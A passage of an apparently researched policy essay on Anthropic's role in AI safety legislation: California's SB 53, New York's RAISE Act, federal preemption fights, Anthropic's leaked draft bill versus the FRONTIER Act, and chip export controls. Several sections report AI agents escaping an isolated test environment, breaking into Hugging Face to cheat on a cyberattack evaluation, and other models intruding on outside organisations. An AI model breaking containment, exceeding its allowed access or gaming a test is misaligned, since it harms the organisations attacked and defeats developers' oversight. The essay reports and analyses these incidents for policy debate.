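Two months later, Anthropic removed from the RSP its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change was public, unlike the quiet retreat Anthropic had warned about. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published framework and explain any changes, but these duties apply only to the compliance document. A company can keep its boldest promises in a separate policy and withdraw them without breaking those rules. It can't lie about them, however, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the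 developer makes them.

The public knows much less about incidents than about plans. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers an online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish its first annual summary in 2027. Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymized, so readers won't learn which models were involved. No fine under the law is publicly known. That could mean companies are complying, or that nobody has checked closely enough.

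### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It was stronger than SB 53, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Jack Clark said on X that Anthropic had no official position, but he criticised the bill's definitions as too broad or unclear. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches could endanger smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, replied that he had written the bill not to apply to small companies. Gounardes had the stronger argument, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Such a company isn't small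 in any ordinary sense, even if it is small compared with Google.

Clark's complaint about vague definitions may have had more merit, but his warning about small companies was most likely to worry a governor, and it came while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill. Anthropic so cast doubt on a strong bill in New York a few months before it endorsed a weaker one in California.

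Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The agreed version cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Anthropic welcomed the law at that point and said it should encourage Congress to act.

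*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and other researchers, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In New York, SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a model she could accept, which may have saved the RAISE Act from a veto, but it also gave the industry a weaker text to cite. If Anthropic deserves part of the credit for SB 53 becoming a model, it also shares the blame for what New York gave up.

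Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report and helped lead Newsom's working group, has since joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. He worked on both reports before he joined, so his hiring isn't evidence that Anthropic shaped them, but it gives the company a senior official who helped design California's approach.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information that would help them cheat on the test. SB 53 was written with this sort of dangerous behaviour in mind. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

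The law's definitions suggest why. The agents broke into another company's systems, so the rule about access to a developer's own model weights didn't apply. OpenAI had arguably lost control of them, but the rule on loss of control requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The rule on deception comes closest, since the agents got around the restrictions on them, but it requires evidence that they deceived OpenAI and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

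When Newsom signed SB 53, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology companies had lobbied successfully to weaken it. The San Francisco Public Press article noted that California required companies to report hacking only if it caused physical harm. New York's bill, as its legislature had passed it, also covered incidents with only the potential for serious harm. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 three days after the September amendments, which limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm.

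Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, says SB 53 also didn't cover several other incidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, and one of Meta's systems gained unauthorised access to another organisation. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public didn't learn of it until Reuters reported it in September.

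A duty to report would have made little difference in the Hugging Face attack, because the victim announced it within days and OpenAI admitted its agents' role on 21 July. It could have mattered much more for the German website, if OpenAI knew about that incident at the time. European law was broader, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act did require a report on the Hugging Face attack, though it might not require one for future incidents.

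SB 1047 would probably have required one too. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed the bill. Its annual audits might have given an outsider a chance to notice weak containment before the agents escaped, though nobody can show that the bill would have stopped them.

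Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." That is only partly true. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not a new definition of critical safety incidents. Legislators can change that definition at any time, as with any law.

### Audits and OpenAI's change of position

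OpenAI asked for such a change before Anthropic did. On 22 August it called on California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the request directly to the attack on Hugging Face.

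OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". Diario TI explains that states would adopt compatible safeguards, which could later form the basis of a national standard. Anthropic has also supported state laws while asking for a federal one, and in December 2025 it wanted Congress to adopt "flexible, lightweight requirements" much like SB 53's. The two companies' positions have therefore moved closer, and on monitoring OpenAI asked for more than the law Anthropic had endorsed requires. This weakens the claim that legislators need Anthropic because no other developer will support regulation, but doesn't refute it, since OpenAI changed its mind only after its own agents had attacked another company, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when doing so was unpopular in the industry.

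States have also begun to bring back the outside checks that California dropped in 2025. In 2026, Illinois passed the country's first law requiring independent safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). SB 315 goes beyond SB 53 because a company is no longer the only judge of whether it is following its own plan. The benefit will depend on what auditors can see and who pays them.

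Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would have made them enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills. Newsom signed two of them the next day, apparently SB 813 and AB 1405, creating what *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* calls the first state framework for independent AI auditing. This sceptical newsletter post objects that audits and incident reports don't address how companies isolate dangerous tests, which is what failed in the Hugging Face attack. That is a good criticism of audits that only check paperwork, though a competent auditor could examine the isolation too.

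The legislators who wrote the state laws evidently didn't think those laws were enough. On 4 September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that outsiders would verify, saying that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Amodei published his own call to pace frontier AI development about a week later, though Anthropic had already endorsed a letter on the subject in July.

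## Federal preemption and Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress could override SB 53, the RAISE Act and every other state AI law, and since 2025 President Trump and much of the AI industry have urged it to do so. Anthropic opposed a moratorium that would have blocked state laws without replacing them. But it has long accepted preemption in exchange for a federal law regulating AI, and its October 2026 draft bill showed how much state power it was willing to give up to get one.

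### The ten-year moratorium

In June 2025 Amodei criticized the moratorium on state AI laws that House Republicans had written into the budget bill. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, his *New York Times* article proposed that the whole industry disclose the sort of information Anthropic already published under its RSP. He thought states could pass narrow disclosure rules in the meantime, as long as a national standard from Congress would later override them. So he objected to Congress overriding state laws without setting a federal transparency standard in their place.

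Anthropic's main rivals were keener on preemption. OpenAI, Google and Meta all supported it, according to Stein-Perlman's comparison of the companies.

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic can't have decided the vote itself. The contest may have been closer before the vote, since senators have little reason to stay on a losing side. Anthropic's opposition would have been most useful then, because it showed that a leading developer could accept state laws. If the moratorium had passed, California probably couldn't have enforced SB 53, so even a small contribution to its defeat would matter, though nobody has shown how large Anthropic's was.

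Samin claims that Jack Clark was already seeking federal preemption in December 2024, six months before Amodei's article. The claim is unverified, and even if it is true, its importance depends on what Clark wanted in return. Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote in October 2026 that since 2024 the company had said Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". Clark may have been proposing that trade. If he instead wanted preemption even without a strong federal standard, that would be much more damaging to Anthropic.

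Cimino's account is also a little generous to his employer. In 2025 Amodei asked for a federal law setting a transparency standard, and that December the company still wanted "flexible, lightweight requirements". Both are fairly weak compared with what Anthropic proposed six months later.

### Preemption without a statute

Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

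An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the order and has argued against each later attempt on similar grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast. But the threat of a lawsuit can affect state law even if no court rules. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change. Butler's group believes the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

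Eight days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that the company had advocated for the state law and wanted a national one. Anthropic was required to comply by January, but it praised the law voluntarily, just after the administration had promised to fight laws of that kind.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while legislators in states with AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Just Security, a legal journal, criticized the White House for borrowing phrases such as "undue burden" from other areas of law. These phrases have no settled meaning in preemption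 cases, so it was unclear which state laws would survive.

The industry argues for preemption on the grounds that companies can't easily obey fifty sets of rules. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association says states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The argument about conflicting rules is also weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI in general, because the main frontier safety laws are California's and those of New York and Illinois, which followed California's example.

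### Anthropic's price for preemption

OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for federal law within eight days of each other in June 2026. OpenAI's plan included duties for developers, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan specified preemption much more fully than the testing methods, risk thresholds and outside assessors that those duties would depend on. If Congress had enacted preemption first, states would have lost their powers before the federal system worked.

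Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. The framework would apply only to very large developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Those developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator publish a review of it.

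The framework also proposed that government should be able to block or deter dangerous models. Under the main approach that Anthropic (2026) described, an agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator finds that a model, even with its safeguards, poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

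The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. To prevent the agency from abusing these powers, legislators could require it to go to court or forbid it to rely on its own assessment of the risk.

Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law should displace state law only for the specific functions Congress took over, and doubtful cases should go to the states. Complying with the federal law would not give a company immunity from lawsuits under state law. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's position with Trump's call for a law that would supersede state rules.

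This condition was much stricter than the one Amodei had named in 2025, when he would have settled for disclosure. But it is hard to apply, because the framework gives legislators a range of options for blocking models and lets them combine these or start with a lighter version. A weak bill might therefore use options Anthropic listed and still fall short of its "strongest measures".

Six days before the framework appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected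 the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The two sponsors rewrote the safety provisions and introduced them in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### The draft that Politico obtained

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework and that Congress should act on these "sensible policies".

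Like the framework, the draft targets the largest developers. They would have to write safety plans, test their models, publish reports on new ones, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and review each developer periodically. A developer could pay its own evaluator, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

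The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a risk that met all of these conditions, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes them:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

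Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The draft barred every other federal department, agency and official from suspending a model.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place, and Cimino said it would preserve whistleblower laws and the ordinary right to sue for harm.

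The spokesperson was right that the draft followed the framework on most of the requirements for developers. It differed most on when the government could stop a developer. In June, Anthropic had suggested that a missing or inadequate evaluation could be enough to delay a developer's next model, and that a "significant" risk could be enough to restrict an existing one. In the draft, the risk had to be imminent. This is a large difference because the worst dangers of AI may give little warning.

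### How the test would have applied to the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents clearly involved two of the three causes in the draft, since it was a cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's controls. But it didn't meet the rest of the test, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading developers had reached that scale.

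The test is about future risk, so the Commerce Department could still have argued that agents capable of this might soon do something far worse. It would probably have lost, because it would have had to convince a judge that the worse event was both foreseeable and imminent. OpenAI didn't admit its agents' role until several days after the attack, and once a developer has contained its agents, it can say that the immediate danger has passed, even if it doesn't know why they escaped or whether its next model will do the same.

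The draft would have helped in a smaller way. Cimino said it required developers to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which fits the attack well. California had decided that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so on this point Anthropic's draft was better than the law it would have replaced. Under the draft, the government would have learned about the escape but could have done little to stop the company from continuing.

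### What safety advocates objected to

Nathan Calvin of Encode said that reading the draft made him "viscerally angry". His main objection, which thezvi reprinted, was to the combined effect of two provisions, one of which made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent and explain in detail why nothing else could prevent it, and the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. The judge would also have to consider how much a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

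The other provision appeared to stop states from enforcing any law or court order that suspended an AI model to protect people from imminent catastrophe. Calvin concluded that the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. Nate Soares said the draft would make it even harder for a court to restrict the development of an AI that threatened humanity.

This objection matters in practice because eight states are suing OpenAI and asking a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. The court may well refuse such a sweeping request, but if Calvin read the draft correctly and Congress had passed it, the states might have been unable to enforce the order even if they won. It is reasonable to argue that one state's judge shouldn't be able to switch off a model that the whole world uses, but then a federal court should be able to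 do it quickly, and the draft would have made the federal power slow and narrow too.

Critics also disliked how the draft handled evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, relayed Hashim's complaint that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licensing and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, thought this would push evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least demanding review. In its June framework, Anthropic had warned that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators, and had suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The draft left out this protection but still had developers pay their evaluators.

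Alex Bores, the New York legislator, argued that by the standard Anthropic had set in June, the draft shouldn't have included any preemption. He said it was weaker than the June framework, and weaker than some state laws on matters such as reporting deadlines and models used inside a company. He is clearly right about the framework, at least if "strongest measures" is read literally. His point about internal use is less certain, because the draft would have let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, and SB 53 doesn't give anyone that power.

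Several critics tried to explain why Anthropic had written the bill this way. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the company was terrified of giving the president a flexible power to shut it down. Anthropic had recently been subject to such a power. On 12 June, two days after it published its framework, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Institute for Law & AI explained that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

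Piper's explanation fits the dates, since the tighter test appeared after the shutdown. It may also partly excuse the company, since Bullock too thought a president might abuse such a power. But Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. If so, the draft might not have prevented a repeat of the June shutdown, while it would have made an order openly justified on safety grounds much harder to get.

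### Cimino's reply and Mowshowitz's rejoinder

Cimino replied to the critics within days, under four headings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, answered each of them.

Cimino said that federal law often overrides state law where safety is at stake, as with nuclear power and high-risk medical devices. He thought any preemption for AI safety should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and should come in exchange for a national policy stronger and broader than the states could achieve separately. He thought common federal rules made sense for disclosing test results and reporting incidents. But he promised to rewrite the draft so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models. Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the original wording but still unacceptable, because the proposed federal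 standard wasn't strong.

The spokesperson first said the draft represented the June framework, but a few days later Cimino promised that Anthropic would revise it to better match the framework's intentions. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic also told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Imprecise wording might explain an ambiguous clause, but Calvin was objecting to one that seemed to take away state courts' powers deliberately.

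On the second topic, blocking models, Cimino conceded that the bar mustn't be too high. He wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals, but he also wanted safeguards against abuse of "substantial" power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told, so Cimino's comparison supports a power to act quickly. He argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

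Mowshowitz has the stronger argument when the danger really is imminent. Wrongly suspending a model costs its developer money for a few days or weeks, but wrongly releasing one could lead to many deaths. His case is weaker if the government abuses the power often, and he admits that the June shutdown was handled terribly and damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology. He sees this as a reason for a formal procedure that companies can quickly challenge.

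Cimino said that Anthropic had copied its harm thresholds directly from California law, that a developer would still be liable for smaller harms, and that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. This defence is accurate but incomplete, because California uses the thresholds mainly to decide what developers must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when anyone could stop a model, so setting them high has much worse consequences. Mowshowitz argued that the thresholds had always been a political compromise, and that the Hugging Face attack had since shown how much they leave out. He also said that such an attack would trigger nothing, which is an overstatement if Cimino was right that developers must report a break in containment.

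Cimino's last section addressed whether the company had learned enough from the summer's incidents. He pointed to the reporting duty and to the court's power over internal use, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement that nobody could have got before the attack. Cimino also promised further proposals on incident reports, independent evaluators, evaluator shopping and the pace of frontier development. He said some of these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

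Mowshowitz's broader complaint was that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would accept, and others will start negotiating from there. Anthropic had offered generous terms to opponents of regulation just before an election that seemed likely to remove many of them from power. The Democrats' victory on 3 November supports his judgment, although Anthropic may reasonably have feared that waiting for a better Congress would mean months in which no federal law applied.

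As of early December, no revised version of the draft is publicly known.

### The FRONTIER Act

Most of the critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two other members from each party. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the act the strongest and most comprehensive AI regulation yet proposed at the federal level. OpenAI's lobbyists backed some of its provisions, according to a Washington Examiner report cited in amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

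| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, reported in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10^25 operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Models above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties need revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The largest developers, apparently as in the framework |
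| Outside evaluators | Independent of the developer; government to explore licensing | Licensed by the Commerce Department for the very largest developers | Registered but not licensed; developers may pay them |
| Grounds for halting a model | Options include a failed evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds, from three causes |
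| Who halts it | An agency, directly or through a court | The government, with a hearing and court review afterwards | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law as strong as the framework | No new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Rules on the same three subjects overridden |

The biggest difference is who has to go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to win in court before it could stop a model from running. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could issue an emergency order first, and the developer could then ask for a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the section-by-section summary from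 the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

In other respects, the two bills are more alike than the critics' anger suggests. The FRONTIER Act also lets the government use its emergency power only when a catastrophe is imminent, so it might not have let anyone stop OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack either. It also makes that power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of licensed evaluators, praised the bill but wanted the government to have tools for making companies fix weaknesses earlier. Anthropic's June framework included something similar, but its October draft did not.

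Both bills also limit state power over the same three subjects. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "new substantive obligations" suggests that states could keep the duties they had already imposed. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's draft would have overridden existing state laws as well as future ones. Some advocates accepted the House version because its preemption was narrower. Nat Purser, who had criticised the sponsors' earlier discussion draft, welcomed the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

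Anthropic had criticised companies for resisting regulation, but it was now offering Congress a bill whose most important power was weaker than in a bill a Republican had already agreed to sponsor. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that a safety-minded developer moves the debate towards stronger rules. Cimino said some members of Congress wouldn't support any bill that didn't restrain regulation. He may be right about them, but Obernolte and two other Republicans had evidently been willing to go further.

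### The Senate talks

Senators were also negotiating a bill that autumn. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Gold's sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

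*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. A headline from Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, cited unnamed sources who told Punchbowl that the senators had been close to a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If true, this would be remarkable evidence of the company's access to lawmakers, but the report is second-hand and leaves out what the disagreements were about. Anthropic might have held out for a stronger power to block models, a narrower override of state laws, or weaker duties for itself. Only the first two would support the case that its advocacy makes up for its contribution to AI capabilities.

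### After the midterms

The Democrats' victory probably changed the terms on which Congress would consider preemption. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the bill's limits on state power with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November.

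Anthropic moved in the same direction 11 days later, when Amodei's second pacing essay asked for federal minimums that states could exceed. This is a much better position than the October draft's. But Trahan, a leading sponsor in the House, had already adopted it after an election that made it politically easier, so Anthropic can't claim much credit for it unless it was privately urging her to change the bill. If Anthropic now lobbies for minimums when Republicans or its rivals propose standards that states can't exceed, that would be better evidence of what it wants than the draft or the essay.

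A federal floor would still leave room for dispute over which of two laws is more protective. For instance, New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while a federal law might allow 15 days but cover many more kinds of incident. A developer could argue that the federal law was stronger overall and displaced New York's. Congress could avoid some of these arguments by requiring a comparison of individual duties instead of whole laws, or by requiring companies to obey both laws.

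The industry still wants a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that a harmonised national approach mattered, not preemption for its own sake. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was happy for the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed freezing state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

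*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress sits in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without enough votes to override a veto from a president who wants to replace state AI laws with a light national standard. Until he signs a bill or Congress overrides his veto, the state laws remain in force, and his task force can keep challenging them in court.

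## Export controls on AI chips

Congress may tighten the limits on selling AI chips to China before it passes any law on AI safety. Anthropic has campaigned publicly for tighter limits since at least January 2025, which has put it in conflict with Nvidia. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### How chip controls work

Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. More computing power predictably produces a more capable model, according to the scaling laws that several of Anthropic's founders helped develop. Computing power also limits how many experiments a developer can run to find better algorithms and how many customers a finished model can serve.

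Only a few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia and AMD design them in America, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the American government stops these companies from selling to China, Chinese developers have to use older or domestic chips. They can make up for lower quality by using more chips, but this takes more money, electricity and time, so they train smaller models or finish later.

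The gap should widen as chips improve, because the controls hold buyers at a fixed level of technology. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited an estimate that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. That seems high, since Anthropic also wrote that chips had doubled in power about every two years. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take more than six years to open, so the permitted chips would already have to be several years behind for the estimate to hold.

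Some evidence suggests that the controls have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that the embargo on advanced chips is his company's main constraint, and that Chinese developers may need up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same results. Anthropic also cited Epoch AI's finding that American developers were increasing the computing power they used for training fivefold each year, while Chinese developers were increasing theirs threefold. If both rates continued, the gap would grow by two thirds every year. But Epoch dates the Chinese slowdown to late 2021, before the United States restricted the best AI chips in the autumn of 2022, so the controls can't have started the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it.

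Chinese companies also have ways around the controls. They can smuggle chips through shell companies in other countries. They have rented computing power in foreign data centres, because American controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Commerce Department began to close this gap only in November 2026. Chinese companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official whom Anthropic hired, told senators that Chinese developers use distillation to make up for their shortage of computing power, and called it a way to "freeload" on American investment (Chhabra 2025).

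China is also building its own chip industry. According to an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggested it might be the most ambitious use of technology as a tool of statecraft in modern history. Earlier controls had applied mainly to China and a small group of other countries, but this rule covered the whole world. It placed few restrictions on close allies, limited how many chips most other countries (Tier 2) could buy, and placed strict controls on adversaries.

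The Trump administration had to decide whether to keep the rule. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House a broader set of recommendations, including a ban on selling China Nvidia's H20, a chip that the existing controls didn't cover. Anthropic also wanted countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting very large data centres full of American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The administration banned H20 sales to China in April.

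Anthropic then asked the Commerce Department to keep the Diffusion Rule and make three changes, which it summarised in Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025):

- Let Tier 2 countries with secure data centres buy more chips if they sign agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling.
- Lower the number of chips that a Tier 2 buyer can order without a licence. The limit was the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, and smugglers could place several orders just below it.
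- Give the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, more money to do so.

Anthropic also wanted the rule to stay in force during any revision. It warned that a pause would encourage Chinese companies to stockpile chips, as they had when they ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the ban.

After Anthropic mentioned smugglers who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed chips alongside live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesperson angrily told it not to "tell tall tales". Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*).

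Anthropic cited press reports of real smuggling, but they are weaker evidence than it implied. One smuggler used a fake pregnancy to conceal about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers. Anthropic's example of a "major smuggling operation" involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each. Those can't have been frontier AI chips, since an H100 cost roughly $23,500 by the company's own figures. Another case did involve Nvidia graphics chips, which were smuggled alongside lobsters. In Anthropic's best example, prosecutors in Singapore alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic said had carried Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

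On 13 May 2025, two weeks after Anthropic's submission and two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That summer Trump also let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

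### The H200 decision and the campaign in Congress

Anthropic next supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Amazon and Microsoft supported it too, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it and negotiators removed it.

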